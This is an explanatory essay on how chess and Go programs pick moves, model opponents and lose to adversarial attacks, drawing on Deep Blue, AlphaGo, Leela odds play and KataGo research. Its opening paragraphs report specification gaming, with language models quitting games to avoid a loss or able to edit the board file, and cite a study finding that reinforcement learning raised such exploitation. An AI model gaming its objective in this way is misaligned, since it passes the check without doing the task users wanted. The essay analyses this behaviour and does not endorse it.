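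When instructed not to lose, models frequently left the game rather than make a move that might lead to a loss. This fully satisfied the instruction without defeating an opponent, so a fixed objective can differ from the goal of a game. If the objective is for a file to record a win, or for no loss to occur, playing well is only one way to achieve it. Deep Blue's designers didn't have this problem during play because their machine compared only chess moves.

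The behaviour also occurs outside board games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests of models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. Every model exploited its instructions at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, substantially increased the rate when it was used to train models to reason. Precautions taken when the models were used reduced the rate but didn't eliminate the behaviour.

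A player can win in an unwelcome way without tampering. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) notes that players sometimes invent strategies that other people disapprove of but that stay within the rules. The essay follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in holding that principles of strategy presuppose the rules of a game but don't follow from them, so no one can tell from the rules alone which strategies people will find acceptable. Lee's bug-hunting move against AlphaGo is an example. He made it by placing a stone on the board on his turn, so he won the game.

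A language-model agent that can edit the board has a choice that Deep Blue never had. If it leaves the board alone, that might be only because its training discouraged editing, or because it never found the board file. But people also learn not to cheat partly from being caught as children, and nobody concludes from this that they don't accept the rules.

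## How a chess program chooses its moves

The motorised wall could work out its best angle from where the player stood and how she had hit the ball. A chess program has a harder problem, because the value of its move depends on what its opponent does next. Programs therefore look ahead, which requires an assumption about how the opponent will reply.

### Trees, scores and best replies

A player usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, as Chabris explains in *The Last Human Champion?*, an article about Deep Blue's 1996 match. If there are always 35, the next two moves can be played in 1,225 ways, the next four in about 1.5 million and the next six in about 1.8 billion. A diagram of the possibilities branches at every move, so programmers call it a *game tree*. Claude Shannon, one of the people who worked out in the late 1940s how a computer could play chess, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible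 games of 40 moves, which is too many for any computer to search.

Shannon saw that a program could examine only the promising moves, as people do, or examine every move for both sides as far ahead as time allowed. He expected the exhaustive method to fail because chess is so complex. He didn't foresee how fast computers would become or what mathematical shortcuts programmers would find.

A program that stops searching before the game is over needs a way to judge the positions it has reached. It uses an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives each position a score. A crude one might count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtract the opponent's total from the program's. Better ones also include other factors, such as how exposed each king is.

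The program then uses these scores to choose a move by *minimax*, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome, over all the opponent's replies, is best. Suppose it is choosing between two moves, A and B, and looks only as far as the opponent's next reply. The replies to A leave the program at +9 or −1, and the replies to B leave it at +1 or 0. The worst outcome is −1 for A and 0 for B, so the program picks B. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the scores at the ends of the branches to the position on the board. At each step, it takes the lowest score if the opponent is to move and the highest if the program is to move.

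B is the better move against a perfect opponent, but A can be better against one who makes mistakes. If the opponent picks replies at random, A is worth 4 on average and B only 0.5. Most opponents are neither perfect nor random, so suppose this one chooses the wrong reply with probability *p*, whichever move the program makes. A is then worth 9*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and B is worth *p*, so A is the better move when *p* is more than one in nine. The program should therefore play A against an opponent known to go wrong in such positions one time in five.

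Minimax doesn't use *p*. It assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, as judged by the program's own evaluation function, and it uses no information about the person at the board. If Anna had taken Kasparov's seat halfway through a game, a pure minimax program would have chosen the same moves against her as against him. In effect, the program treats Kasparov as someone who scores positions exactly as it does and wants the score to be as low as possible.

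The most important shortcut is *alpha-beta pruning*, which always produces a move as good as full minimax would, with much less work. Suppose the program examines B first and finds that it is worth 0. It then turns to A, and the first reply it tries leads to −1. Under minimax, A can now be worth −1 at most, so the program drops A without examining the other reply, a blunder by the opponent that would have led to +9.

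### Deep Blue's search

The machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996 used about 200 custom chess chips and examined about 100 million positions a second, according to Chabris. The 1997 machine was about twice as fast, so it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. That was enough to look about twelve moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and much further along forcing lines such as a series of checks.

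Deep Blue needed pruning because twelve moves with 35 options each give more than three billion billion lines. If a program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number to roughly its square root, or about two billion. Deep Blue therefore never examined most of the possible games against Kasparov, including most of those in which he blundered.

Deep Blue's evaluation function used thousands of features of a position. The team set many of the features' weights by hand, based on human judgements about chess in general, such as how much a weak pawn matters.

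Deep Blue played some moves without searching. It first looked up the position in an opening book and, if the book had a move, played it immediately. Otherwise it used an extended book, based on grandmasters' games, that gave some moves bonuses and others penalties, depending partly on how often grandmasters had played them. The search usually took these adjustments into account, but if a bonus was large enough, the machine could play the move without searching.

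People made other decisions for Deep Blue, such as whether to accept a draw. In the fifth game of the 1996 match, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured him, so a program that applied minimax to the offer would presumably have accepted. Its team refused because they wanted to learn more about the machine, and Deep Blue lost the game.

### Wiener's admirals

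Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician best known for his work on control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that perfect play was the right model for a contest. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that a player of noughts and crosses can consider every possibility and prepare the best reply to each. But he argued that nobody can do this in a game as complicated as draughts, and that there is no reason to think it would be the best policy against an opponent who also has limits.

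Wiener compares chess to war. Nelson could be bold because he knew that the continental navies had less experience than the British fleet. If he had assumed that the enemy would use the best possible strategy, he would have faced a long, indecisive conflict that he might have lost. Napoleon also used what he knew of the rigidity of Wurmser, an Austrian general. Wiener thinks a chess player may likewise play against an opponent whose habits he has learned from past games, rather than against an "ideal, nonexisting, perfect antagonist".

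This is good advice, but it carries a risk that Wiener mentions only indirectly. The Lichess blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the risk with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random, with equal probability, cannot be exploited. If she notices that her opponent always plays rock, she should switch to paper, but then he can switch to scissors. Similarly, a program that plays A in the hope of +9 gets −1 if the opponent finds the right reply, whereas B guarantees at least 0.

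How much the assumption of best replies weakens a program's play therefore depends on the opponent. It probably made little difference to Deep Blue against Kasparov, because in most positions his chance of making a large mistake was well below one in nine. Against a beginner, Deep Blue would have missed many opportunities but won anyway. The assumption becomes a serious handicap when the program starts from a position it ought to lose. If every move loses against best replies, minimax does little to help the program choose one that a human might answer badly.

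### Programs that expect mistakes

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by having the stronger player start without a piece, which is called giving *odds*. Until 2023, even the best programs giving such odds could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player, according to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025).

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, combines a tree search with a neural network. Its Contempt setting, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, specifies how much weaker the opponent is, for instance by 400 points on the Elo rating scale. A player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points out of eleven. Leela then looks for sharper positions, to a degree that suits the difference. This works well in odds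 games, where Sadler says playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse, perhaps by giving up two more pawns, to get winning chances. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds-giving programs on his home computers, credits a developer known as Naphthalin with the idea of using Contempt in this way.

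Joshi had noticed that these programs played better when they searched more positions, but only up to a point, after which they got worse. In games without a queen against one fixed opponent, the ordinary search won 23 per cent with 100 positions per move and 35 per cent with 800, but only 25 per cent with 20,000. As the program searched further, it found better replies for the other side and played more like an ordinary strong program, which is poorly suited to odds chess.

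Joshi's solution was to limit how much the imagined opponent improves during the search. Leela's search visits positions repeatedly, and ordinarily it gives more visits to replies that turn out well for the side making them. In the modified search, this continues on the opponent's turns only until a position has received a set number of visits, after which the proportions no longer change. If the limit is ten, and seven visits went to one reply and three to another, the program then picks the first reply 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, however bad either turns out to be. On its own turns, the program keeps searching for the best move. With this change, it won 37 per cent with 100 positions, 58 per cent with 800 and 82 per cent with 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points in online games against people.

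The frozen proportions do the same job as *p* in the example with A and B. They come from the program's own initial assessment of the position, not from a study of the human opponent, so the imagined opponent is roughly a copy of the program that looks less far ahead. Experience with people comes in elsewhere. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a network specialised for odds games and an opening book that Kaufman compiled partly from results against human players.

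Most of the published results come from people who work on the project, including Kaufman, who posted in the forum threads *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The column *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) and *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, cover two of the matches independently. The most recent result is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, bullet means about a minute per player for the whole game, blitz a few minutes, rapid somewhat longer, and classical an hour or more.

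| Grandmaster | Leela started without | Speed | Score, Leela first | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | a knight | rapid and blitz | 3–7 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Awonder Liang | a knight | rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ | Leela Chess Zero |
| Joel Benjamin | a knight | classical | 3½–4½ | VnExpress |
| Fabiano Caruana | a knight | blitz | 8½–½ | Kaufman, in Blass's thread |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz | 14–2 | The Spectator |
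| Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | blitz | 9½–4½ | Kaufman |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a queen | bullet | drawn | Kaufman |
| Jeffery Xiong | a queen, for the opponent's knight | blitz | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Navara played an ordinary Leela network with Contempt in March 2024. Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played the specialised network in December. The change of network probably explains much of the difference between their results. Xiong won a $300 prize for scoring above 50% over thirty games in a row. Several other grandmasters tried, but he was the only player to succeed.

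Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, won his match in January 2025. He also had far more time to think than the players in the blitz games. These programs depend on human mistakes, and people make fewer of them when they have more time. The same pattern appears at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 39 blitz games, lost 9 and drew 11 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. In classical games against a much weaker field with no grandmasters, Leela won 18, lost 5 and drew 8. Everyone in that field who beat Leela played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some people who played with 92 per cent accuracy lost.

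The Contempt setting may explain why Leela avoided a draw in the later games against Benjamin. With Contempt switched on, a program's calculations assume a weaker opponent, so it rates playing on above a draw, whatever the match score. VnExpress noted that Leela could have forced a draw but played weaker moves to keep winning chances, and commented that it seemed to be aware that it had to win. Contempt could lead to the same moves without any such awareness.

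In Jerusalem, the same kind of setting had the opposite effect. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the program "assumes" an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela therefore treats a draw as acceptable and often allows one by repeating moves. Some weaker players took these draws in games they might well have lost if they had played on. Nelson would have noticed whom he was facing, but Leela assumed the same strength for a 1900-rated player as for a master, because its settings fixed that assumption without regard to the player's actual habits.

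Still, the complaint that a machine has no representation of its opponent doesn't fully apply to these programs. When Leela plays at odds, it represents its opponent as a player who makes mistakes, and it chooses moves because such a player is likely to answer them badly. People do something similar when they set traps for a stranger in the park. There is therefore more reason to say that Leela plays against a human being than to say it of Deep Blue. This doesn't show that Leela intends anything, because the numbers that represent a fallible opponent are still only part of a calculation of which move scores best.

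### Losing to a table

Some programs finish all their calculations before the game begins. A *tablebase* is a file that gives the result of best play for every position with a small number of pieces. A computer builds it backwards, starting from every checkmate that is possible with those pieces. It marks as a win every position in which the player to move can reach one of these checkmates. It then marks as a loss every position in which all legal moves lead to a marked win for the other side. It repeats these two steps, working back from the newly marked positions, until it can mark no more. The remaining positions are draws.

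Existing tablebases cover chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program that reaches one of these positions can look up a perfect move. It doesn't need an evaluation function, because the table contains actual results rather than estimates.

In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer showed that draughts, which Americans call checkers, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The team had built tables for every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until they had connected enough lines to the tables to prove that each side can always hold the draw, which didn't require solving every position that could arise. A program that follows their solution never loses, and in principle it could read all its moves from a stored list.

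Nobody has solved chess, but philosophers have discussed what would follow if somebody did. On the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers (2014), Richard Heck writes that a computer that simply made the best move at each stage of solved chess would clearly involve no intelligence. William Rapaport mentions the possible reply that if behaviour counts as intelligent, how a machine produces it may not matter. The questioner was troubled by the strange consequence that imperfect play might show more intelligence than perfect play. Wiener might have found this less strange, since he thought that judging an opponent's limits was much of the skill.

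Whether such a computer would be an opponent is a separate question. Suppose Anna has a king and a rook against a king and a queen. A clerk who doesn't know how to play chess looks up each position in an enormous printed table and makes the move listed there for the other side. Anna loses, although nobody and nothing compared one move with another during the game.

The timing of the comparisons probably matters less than it seems, although making them all before the game may appear to leave no opponent, only a very long book. People who play chess by post sometimes send conditional moves, such as "if you take my bishop, I take your rook". A player who follows such a line may lose while her opponent is asleep, but she has still lost to him. A tablebase is like a list of conditional moves for every position, each chosen because it leads to the best available result. If the computer had built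 the table for Dummett's variant of chess, in which players try to be checkmated, the entries would be different, but the lottery's moves would be the same.

The sleeping player wrote his moves himself and wanted them to win, whereas no one chose the table's entries one by one. The sceptic can fairly point to this difference, but no one chose the moves that Deep Blue found by searching at the board either. If a lack of intention disqualifies the table, it disqualifies Deep Blue for the same reason, whether or not the answers are stored.

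Unlike most opponents, a table that records only wins, draws and losses also has no way to favor moves that make Anna more likely to go wrong. In a won position this doesn't matter, because the table's moves give her no way out. In a drawn position, it rates all drawing moves equally, though one might leave her a single safe reply that is hard to find and another might leave her twenty.

A player can lose from a drawn position only by making a mistake, even against another person, because no move can turn a draw into a win if the other side always replies correctly. But a human opponent usually tries to make the correct reply hard to find, and Leela's moves in odds games have the same effect. A perfect table would have marked some of those moves as losing, yet Caruana lost to them with an extra knight. He seems a better example than Anna of somebody whom a machine has actually opposed.

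## How AlphaGo chose its moves

Deep Blue's evaluation function worked because people could put rough numbers on things like a weak pawn or an exposed king. Go was harder to score this way because all the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on others that may be on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, no scientist found rules of thumb for Go that worked well, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing against themselves. More search wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

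*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described DeepMind's solution, AlphaGo, about six weeks before the match in Seoul. AlphaGo had by then beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It relied on neural networks, which are formulas with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure compares a network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers.

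### Imitating people, then playing itself

AlphaGo's *policy network* assigns a probability, *p*(*a*|*s*), to each legal move, *a*, in a position, *s*. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between highly ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, the training slightly raised the probability of the human's move. The trained network correctly predicted the human's move in 57 per cent of positions not used in training, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. At this stage, the network was trained only to predict human moves, not to win, so a perfect imitator would repeat strong players' common mistakes.

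DeepMind then copied the network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games in a day, each against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. Each game was scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the network's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This also made blunders in won games more probable, but blunders are more common in lost games, so over many games they became rarer.

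The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitator. Silver and colleagues used a pool of opponents to keep the network from fitting too closely to its current version. A program that only faces one opponent may learn to beat that opponent but few others.

A further network, the *value network*, takes a position and estimates the outcome for the player whose turn it is, as a number *v*(*s*) between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A value of 0.8 corresponds to winning 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, the network memorised who had won each game and did badly on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and labelled each with its game's result.

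The value network estimated how often the player to move would win if AlphaGo's own policy played both sides from that position. AlphaGo had no separate estimate of how often Lee Sedol would lose from the same position.

The version that played Lee was slightly different. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it had larger networks, and that its value network learned from fast games that the whole AlphaGo program, not just its policy network, played against itself.

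### How the search divides its time

AlphaGo could examine only a tiny part of the game tree, so it needed a way to decide where to look. It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which runs many simulations, each an imagined continuation from the position on the board. For every legal move *a* in a position *s* that the search has reached, it stores:

- *P*(*s*, *a*), the move's *prior probability*, which the policy network supplies before any search
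- *N*(*s*, *a*), the number of times that simulations have tried the move (its *visits*)
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average evaluation of the positions that those simulations led to

At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*). The second term is a bonus:

*u*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) ÷ (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The index *b* runs over all the legal moves in the position, so the number under the square root is the total visits to those moves. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, and DeepMind set it to 5 against Fan Hui. The bonus grows with a move's prior probability and shrinks as the move collects visits.

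The bonus gives an unlikely move a brief trial, but the move needs good results to get more simulations. Suppose simulations have passed through a position 10,000 times. The square root is 100, so the bonus is 500 × *P* ÷ (1 + *N*). A popular move with a prior of 0.4 and 7,999 visits has a bonus of 0.025, while a move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of 0.05. If their *Q* values are equal, the search tries the unlikely move. Its bonus drops to 0.025 after one visit and 0.005 after nine. To keep being chosen, it then needs a *Q* about 0.02 higher than the popular move's, which means a chance of winning one percentage point higher.

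When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, which can be called *s*ᴸ, the program evaluates it in two ways and mixes the answers:

*V*(*s*ᴸ) = (1 − λ) × *v*(*s*ᴸ) + λ × *z*ᴸ

The value network supplies *v*(*s*ᴸ). The other number, *z*ᴸ, is the result of a *rollout*, in which a crude but fast policy plays both sides to the end of the game. This policy takes two millionths of a second to choose a move and predicts a human expert's move only 24 per cent of the time. The mixing constant λ is one half, so the two numbers count equally in *V*. The program then adds one visit to each move along the simulated line and uses *V* to update the moves' *Q* values. When its time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

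The network trained to imitate people provided better priors than the one trained by self-play, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. With this guidance, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

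### Where the opponent comes in

The search also chooses the opponent's moves, using the same rule but with evaluations from the opponent's side, so that +0.8 for AlphaGo counts as −0.8. For both players, the priors come from the same policy network and the rollouts use the same fast policy. The search therefore simulates Lee as a copy of AlphaGo. With more simulations, it spends a growing share of its visits on the copy's best replies, and in the limit it agrees with minimax.

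In 2016, this imagined opponent played somewhat like a human, because the priors came from human games. On Lee's turns, the search first explored the moves a strong player on KGS would probably make. Still, as with minimax, no part of the calculation depended on who was playing.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without human games. It started with random weights and trained only by playing itself. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer used rollouts. In each position, it ran a search, which usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its value estimate towards the result of the game. This improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero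 won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained network was beating it within a day. The self-trained network also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners meet ladders, a sequence of captures, early on, but the network learned them late in its training.

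AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the objective had to change because chess games can be drawn. AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning, but AlphaZero maximises the expected outcome, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose one move leads to a win half the time and a draw otherwise, and another leads to a win 70 per cent of the time and a loss otherwise. The first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.4, so AlphaZero would choose the first, while a program that counted only wins would choose the second.

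AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of the games in a test match. AlphaZero did not use this test and always trained by playing its latest version against itself. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, which had won the main computer chess championship in 2016.

### Winning by half a point

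AlphaGo's objective was to win by any margin. The outcome *z* is +1 whether the win is by half a point or by fifty. Half a point was the smallest possible margin in these games because White received 7½ points as compensation for moving second.

Suppose AlphaGo is choosing between two moves near the end of a game. Move X wins 90 per cent of the time, usually by half a point, and move Y wins 80 per cent of the time, by fifteen points on average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, X is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and Y is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program picks X.

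If DeepMind had made the average margin the objective, AlphaGo would have chosen Y. Suppose every win after X is by half a point, and losses after either move average ten points. X then averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55 points, and Y averages 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. The program would rate X as a slightly losing move, although X wins nine games out of ten.

AlphaGo gives up about fourteen points by playing X. It would choose X just as readily if X usually won by forty points, so it isn't aiming for a close score. In this it differs from a player who gives up points after relaxing in a safe game, or a teacher who keeps the score close to spare a pupil's feelings. When nearly every move wins, AlphaGo's estimates of each move's chance of winning differ very little, and it may give up points for no visible reason.

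One could as easily call X ruthless as merciful, since it leaves the opponent the smaller chance of winning. Unlike "merciful", that description would help someone predict the program's next move. But X isn't an especially inhuman choice, because professionals who are ahead also give up points for safety. A human opponent who knew this might not read anything personal into it.

AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, so the margin is a poor guide to how close a game was. Only one of its five formal games against Fan Hui was decided by counting the score, and AlphaGo won it by 2½ points. Fan Hui resigned the other four. Even in the game with the narrow margin, AlphaGo's win could have been almost certain long before the end.

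### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo played the 37th move of the second game in Seoul, and it surprised the professional commentators. People often put the odds against it at ten thousand to one. *Move 37*, a short online account by Envisioning, explains this figure as the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human player would choose the move. The figure is easy to misread as the chance that the move would work or that AlphaGo would play it.

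The estimate served as the move's prior in the search. Such a prior gives a move little help, as the example with 10,000 simulations shows. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move must have had a very high *Q* to make up for the low prior. The post also notes that the search itself involves chance, for instance in the rollouts, so the same trained program might not have played the move every time.

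The move's unfamiliarity counted against it in AlphaGo's search, because a move with a low prior gets a small bonus, but AlphaGo played it anyway. A person might have played a move like this to unsettle Lee. Two games later, by contrast, Lee chose his own famous move because of what he thought it would do to AlphaGo, if his 2026 account is right.

AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game when Lee Sedol played move 78, and it answered with a mistake. Hassabis reported during the game that the program's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply only around move 87. He added that when he said AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he just meant the output of the value network. AlphaGo's play then deteriorated, and it eventually resigned.

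Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, explained a few months later that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation after move 78, and that the team had since fixed the problem. A low prior for Lee's move would explain part of the failure, because the search would have spent few simulations on the move beforehand and AlphaGo could have allowed it without analyzing it much. But this doesn't explain why AlphaGo still answered badly once the stone was on the board and the search could start from there. The networks had probably misjudged the new position as well.

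The objective may help explain the bad moves that followed. A human player who is behind usually tries to keep the score close and make the game complicated. AlphaGo's objective didn't reward a close score, because a loss by one point and a loss by thirty both counted as −1. Its search also didn't favor moves that a tired human would find hard to answer, since it modeled the opponent as a copy of AlphaGo. In a lost position, the estimates for all moves were close to −1, so the program, like minimax, had little basis for choosing among them.

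### How weak players beat KataGo

Lee found one weakness in AlphaGo over five games. Several years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

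Self-play programs use their own network to predict the other side's moves, since the other side is a copy. The adversary always faced KataGo, so the researchers changed its search to use KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the adversary only on the adversary's own moves. Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the adversary therefore modeled one particular opponent.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won under the scoring rules KataGo was using. A Go player could fairly call this a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

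The new adversary won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first built a small group, which KataGo surrounded with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounded the ring. KataGo missed many chances to save the ring and lost a huge group. KataGo's network typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

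This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 97 per cent when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it, but people can copy its attack. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have used the attack against other leading Go programs.

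The likely cause is that rings of this kind rarely come up when a program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn to judge them, as a commenter explains on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this research. A strong player has no reason to build one against another strong player, and KataGo practised only against strong copies of itself.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried defences of their own.

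| Version of KataGo | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, with more such training | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, the same network | "gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
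| May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Special version after nine rounds of defence | new cyclic | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo had different amounts of search. More search helps KataGo. The attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

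In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This attack doesn't involve cyclic groups, which suggests that they are only one of the gaps that self-play left in KataGo's training.

To make the special version, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat all the earlier attackers if it had enough search. They then trained a new attacker, not used in those rounds, with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defence, and it won 81 per cent of its games. It also used a cyclic attack, in a form that a human player would find no harder to handle than the others.

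The researchers also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. But a Go program they trained with a different type of network, a vision transformer, also lost to cyclic attacks. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, although they haven't proved it.

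The newest network they tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's training continued after that, and its developers announced a new version in April 2025. Some later networks may therefore resist these particular attacks, but the earlier defences give little reason to expect them to resist newly trained ones. KataGo also has limits in ordinary play. The professional Shin Jin-seo has reportedly beaten it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using such an attack.

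### Strong against whom?

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another, but no set of ratings can describe these results, because the adversary would have to be rated both above and below the amateurs.

A program's strength is therefore relative to a range of opponents. Self-play measures it against the opponents met in training, which are versions of the program itself. The win estimates that guide its moves also depend on the opponent. If the value network gives move X a 90 per cent chance of winning, that is a forecast for games against an opponent that plays much like the program. The forecast is often good for human opponents too, since strong human play has a lot in common with the program's. Against the adversary, KataGo's forecast of a 99 per cent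 chance of winning was repeatedly wrong.

AlphaGo's four wins in Seoul still count, because Lee had not taken part in its training and the match was a real test against a different kind of player. But the conditions favoured AlphaGo. KataGo's adversary could practise against a fixed copy of its opponent for as long as the researchers were willing to pay for the computers, whereas Lee had to learn how AlphaGo played during the match itself. He had already lost three games by the time he found move 78.

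## Conflict, game and optimisation compared

In the fourth game in Seoul, Lee Sedol was trying to beat AlphaGo, and AlphaGo was running simulations in which a copy of itself took Lee's place. A sports reporter might call this a conflict, a mathematician a game (in a technical sense that has little to do with playing), and an engineer an optimisation. All three could be right, but each description requires different things to be true of Lee and AlphaGo.

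### What a conflict requires

A conflict, as people usually understand it, needs two sides with incompatible interests. Lee had an interest in winning because his reputation and prize money were at stake. AlphaGo had no such interest, because winning left it no better off than losing would have. By that definition, Lee and AlphaGo were not in conflict, however hard the games were.

Some writers define conflict more broadly. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who became a leading peace researcher, distinguished three kinds of conflict in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond* summarises Rapoport's definitions. A *fight* is a series of stimuli and reactions that neither side plans or conducts rationally. A *game* is a conflict that the sides conduct rationally, with limits on the means they may use. In a *debate*, each side tries to convince the other by changing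 how it thinks, rather than to eliminate or outwit it.

Two neighbours who keep turning up their music in response to each other are having a fight in Rapoport's sense, even if neither has any idea what winning would be. His scheme therefore includes conflicts in which nobody intends to win. AlphaGo wasn't in a fight, because it calculated its moves rather than reacting to provocation. The match fits his definition of a game better, if choosing moves by their scores counts as acting rationally.

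Human players often debate as well as play. After a game they argue about where the loser went wrong, and each may change the other's mind. Lee couldn't do this with AlphaGo because he had no way to give it a reason to think its estimate of a position was wrong. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) objected that Rapoport assumed the parties to a conflict have similar minds and want to resolve it, and that neither was true of the United States and the Soviet Union. The objection matters most for debates, since persuading people depends on understanding how they think. It matters less for games, since Lee and AlphaGo finished five of them despite being much less alike than any two governments.

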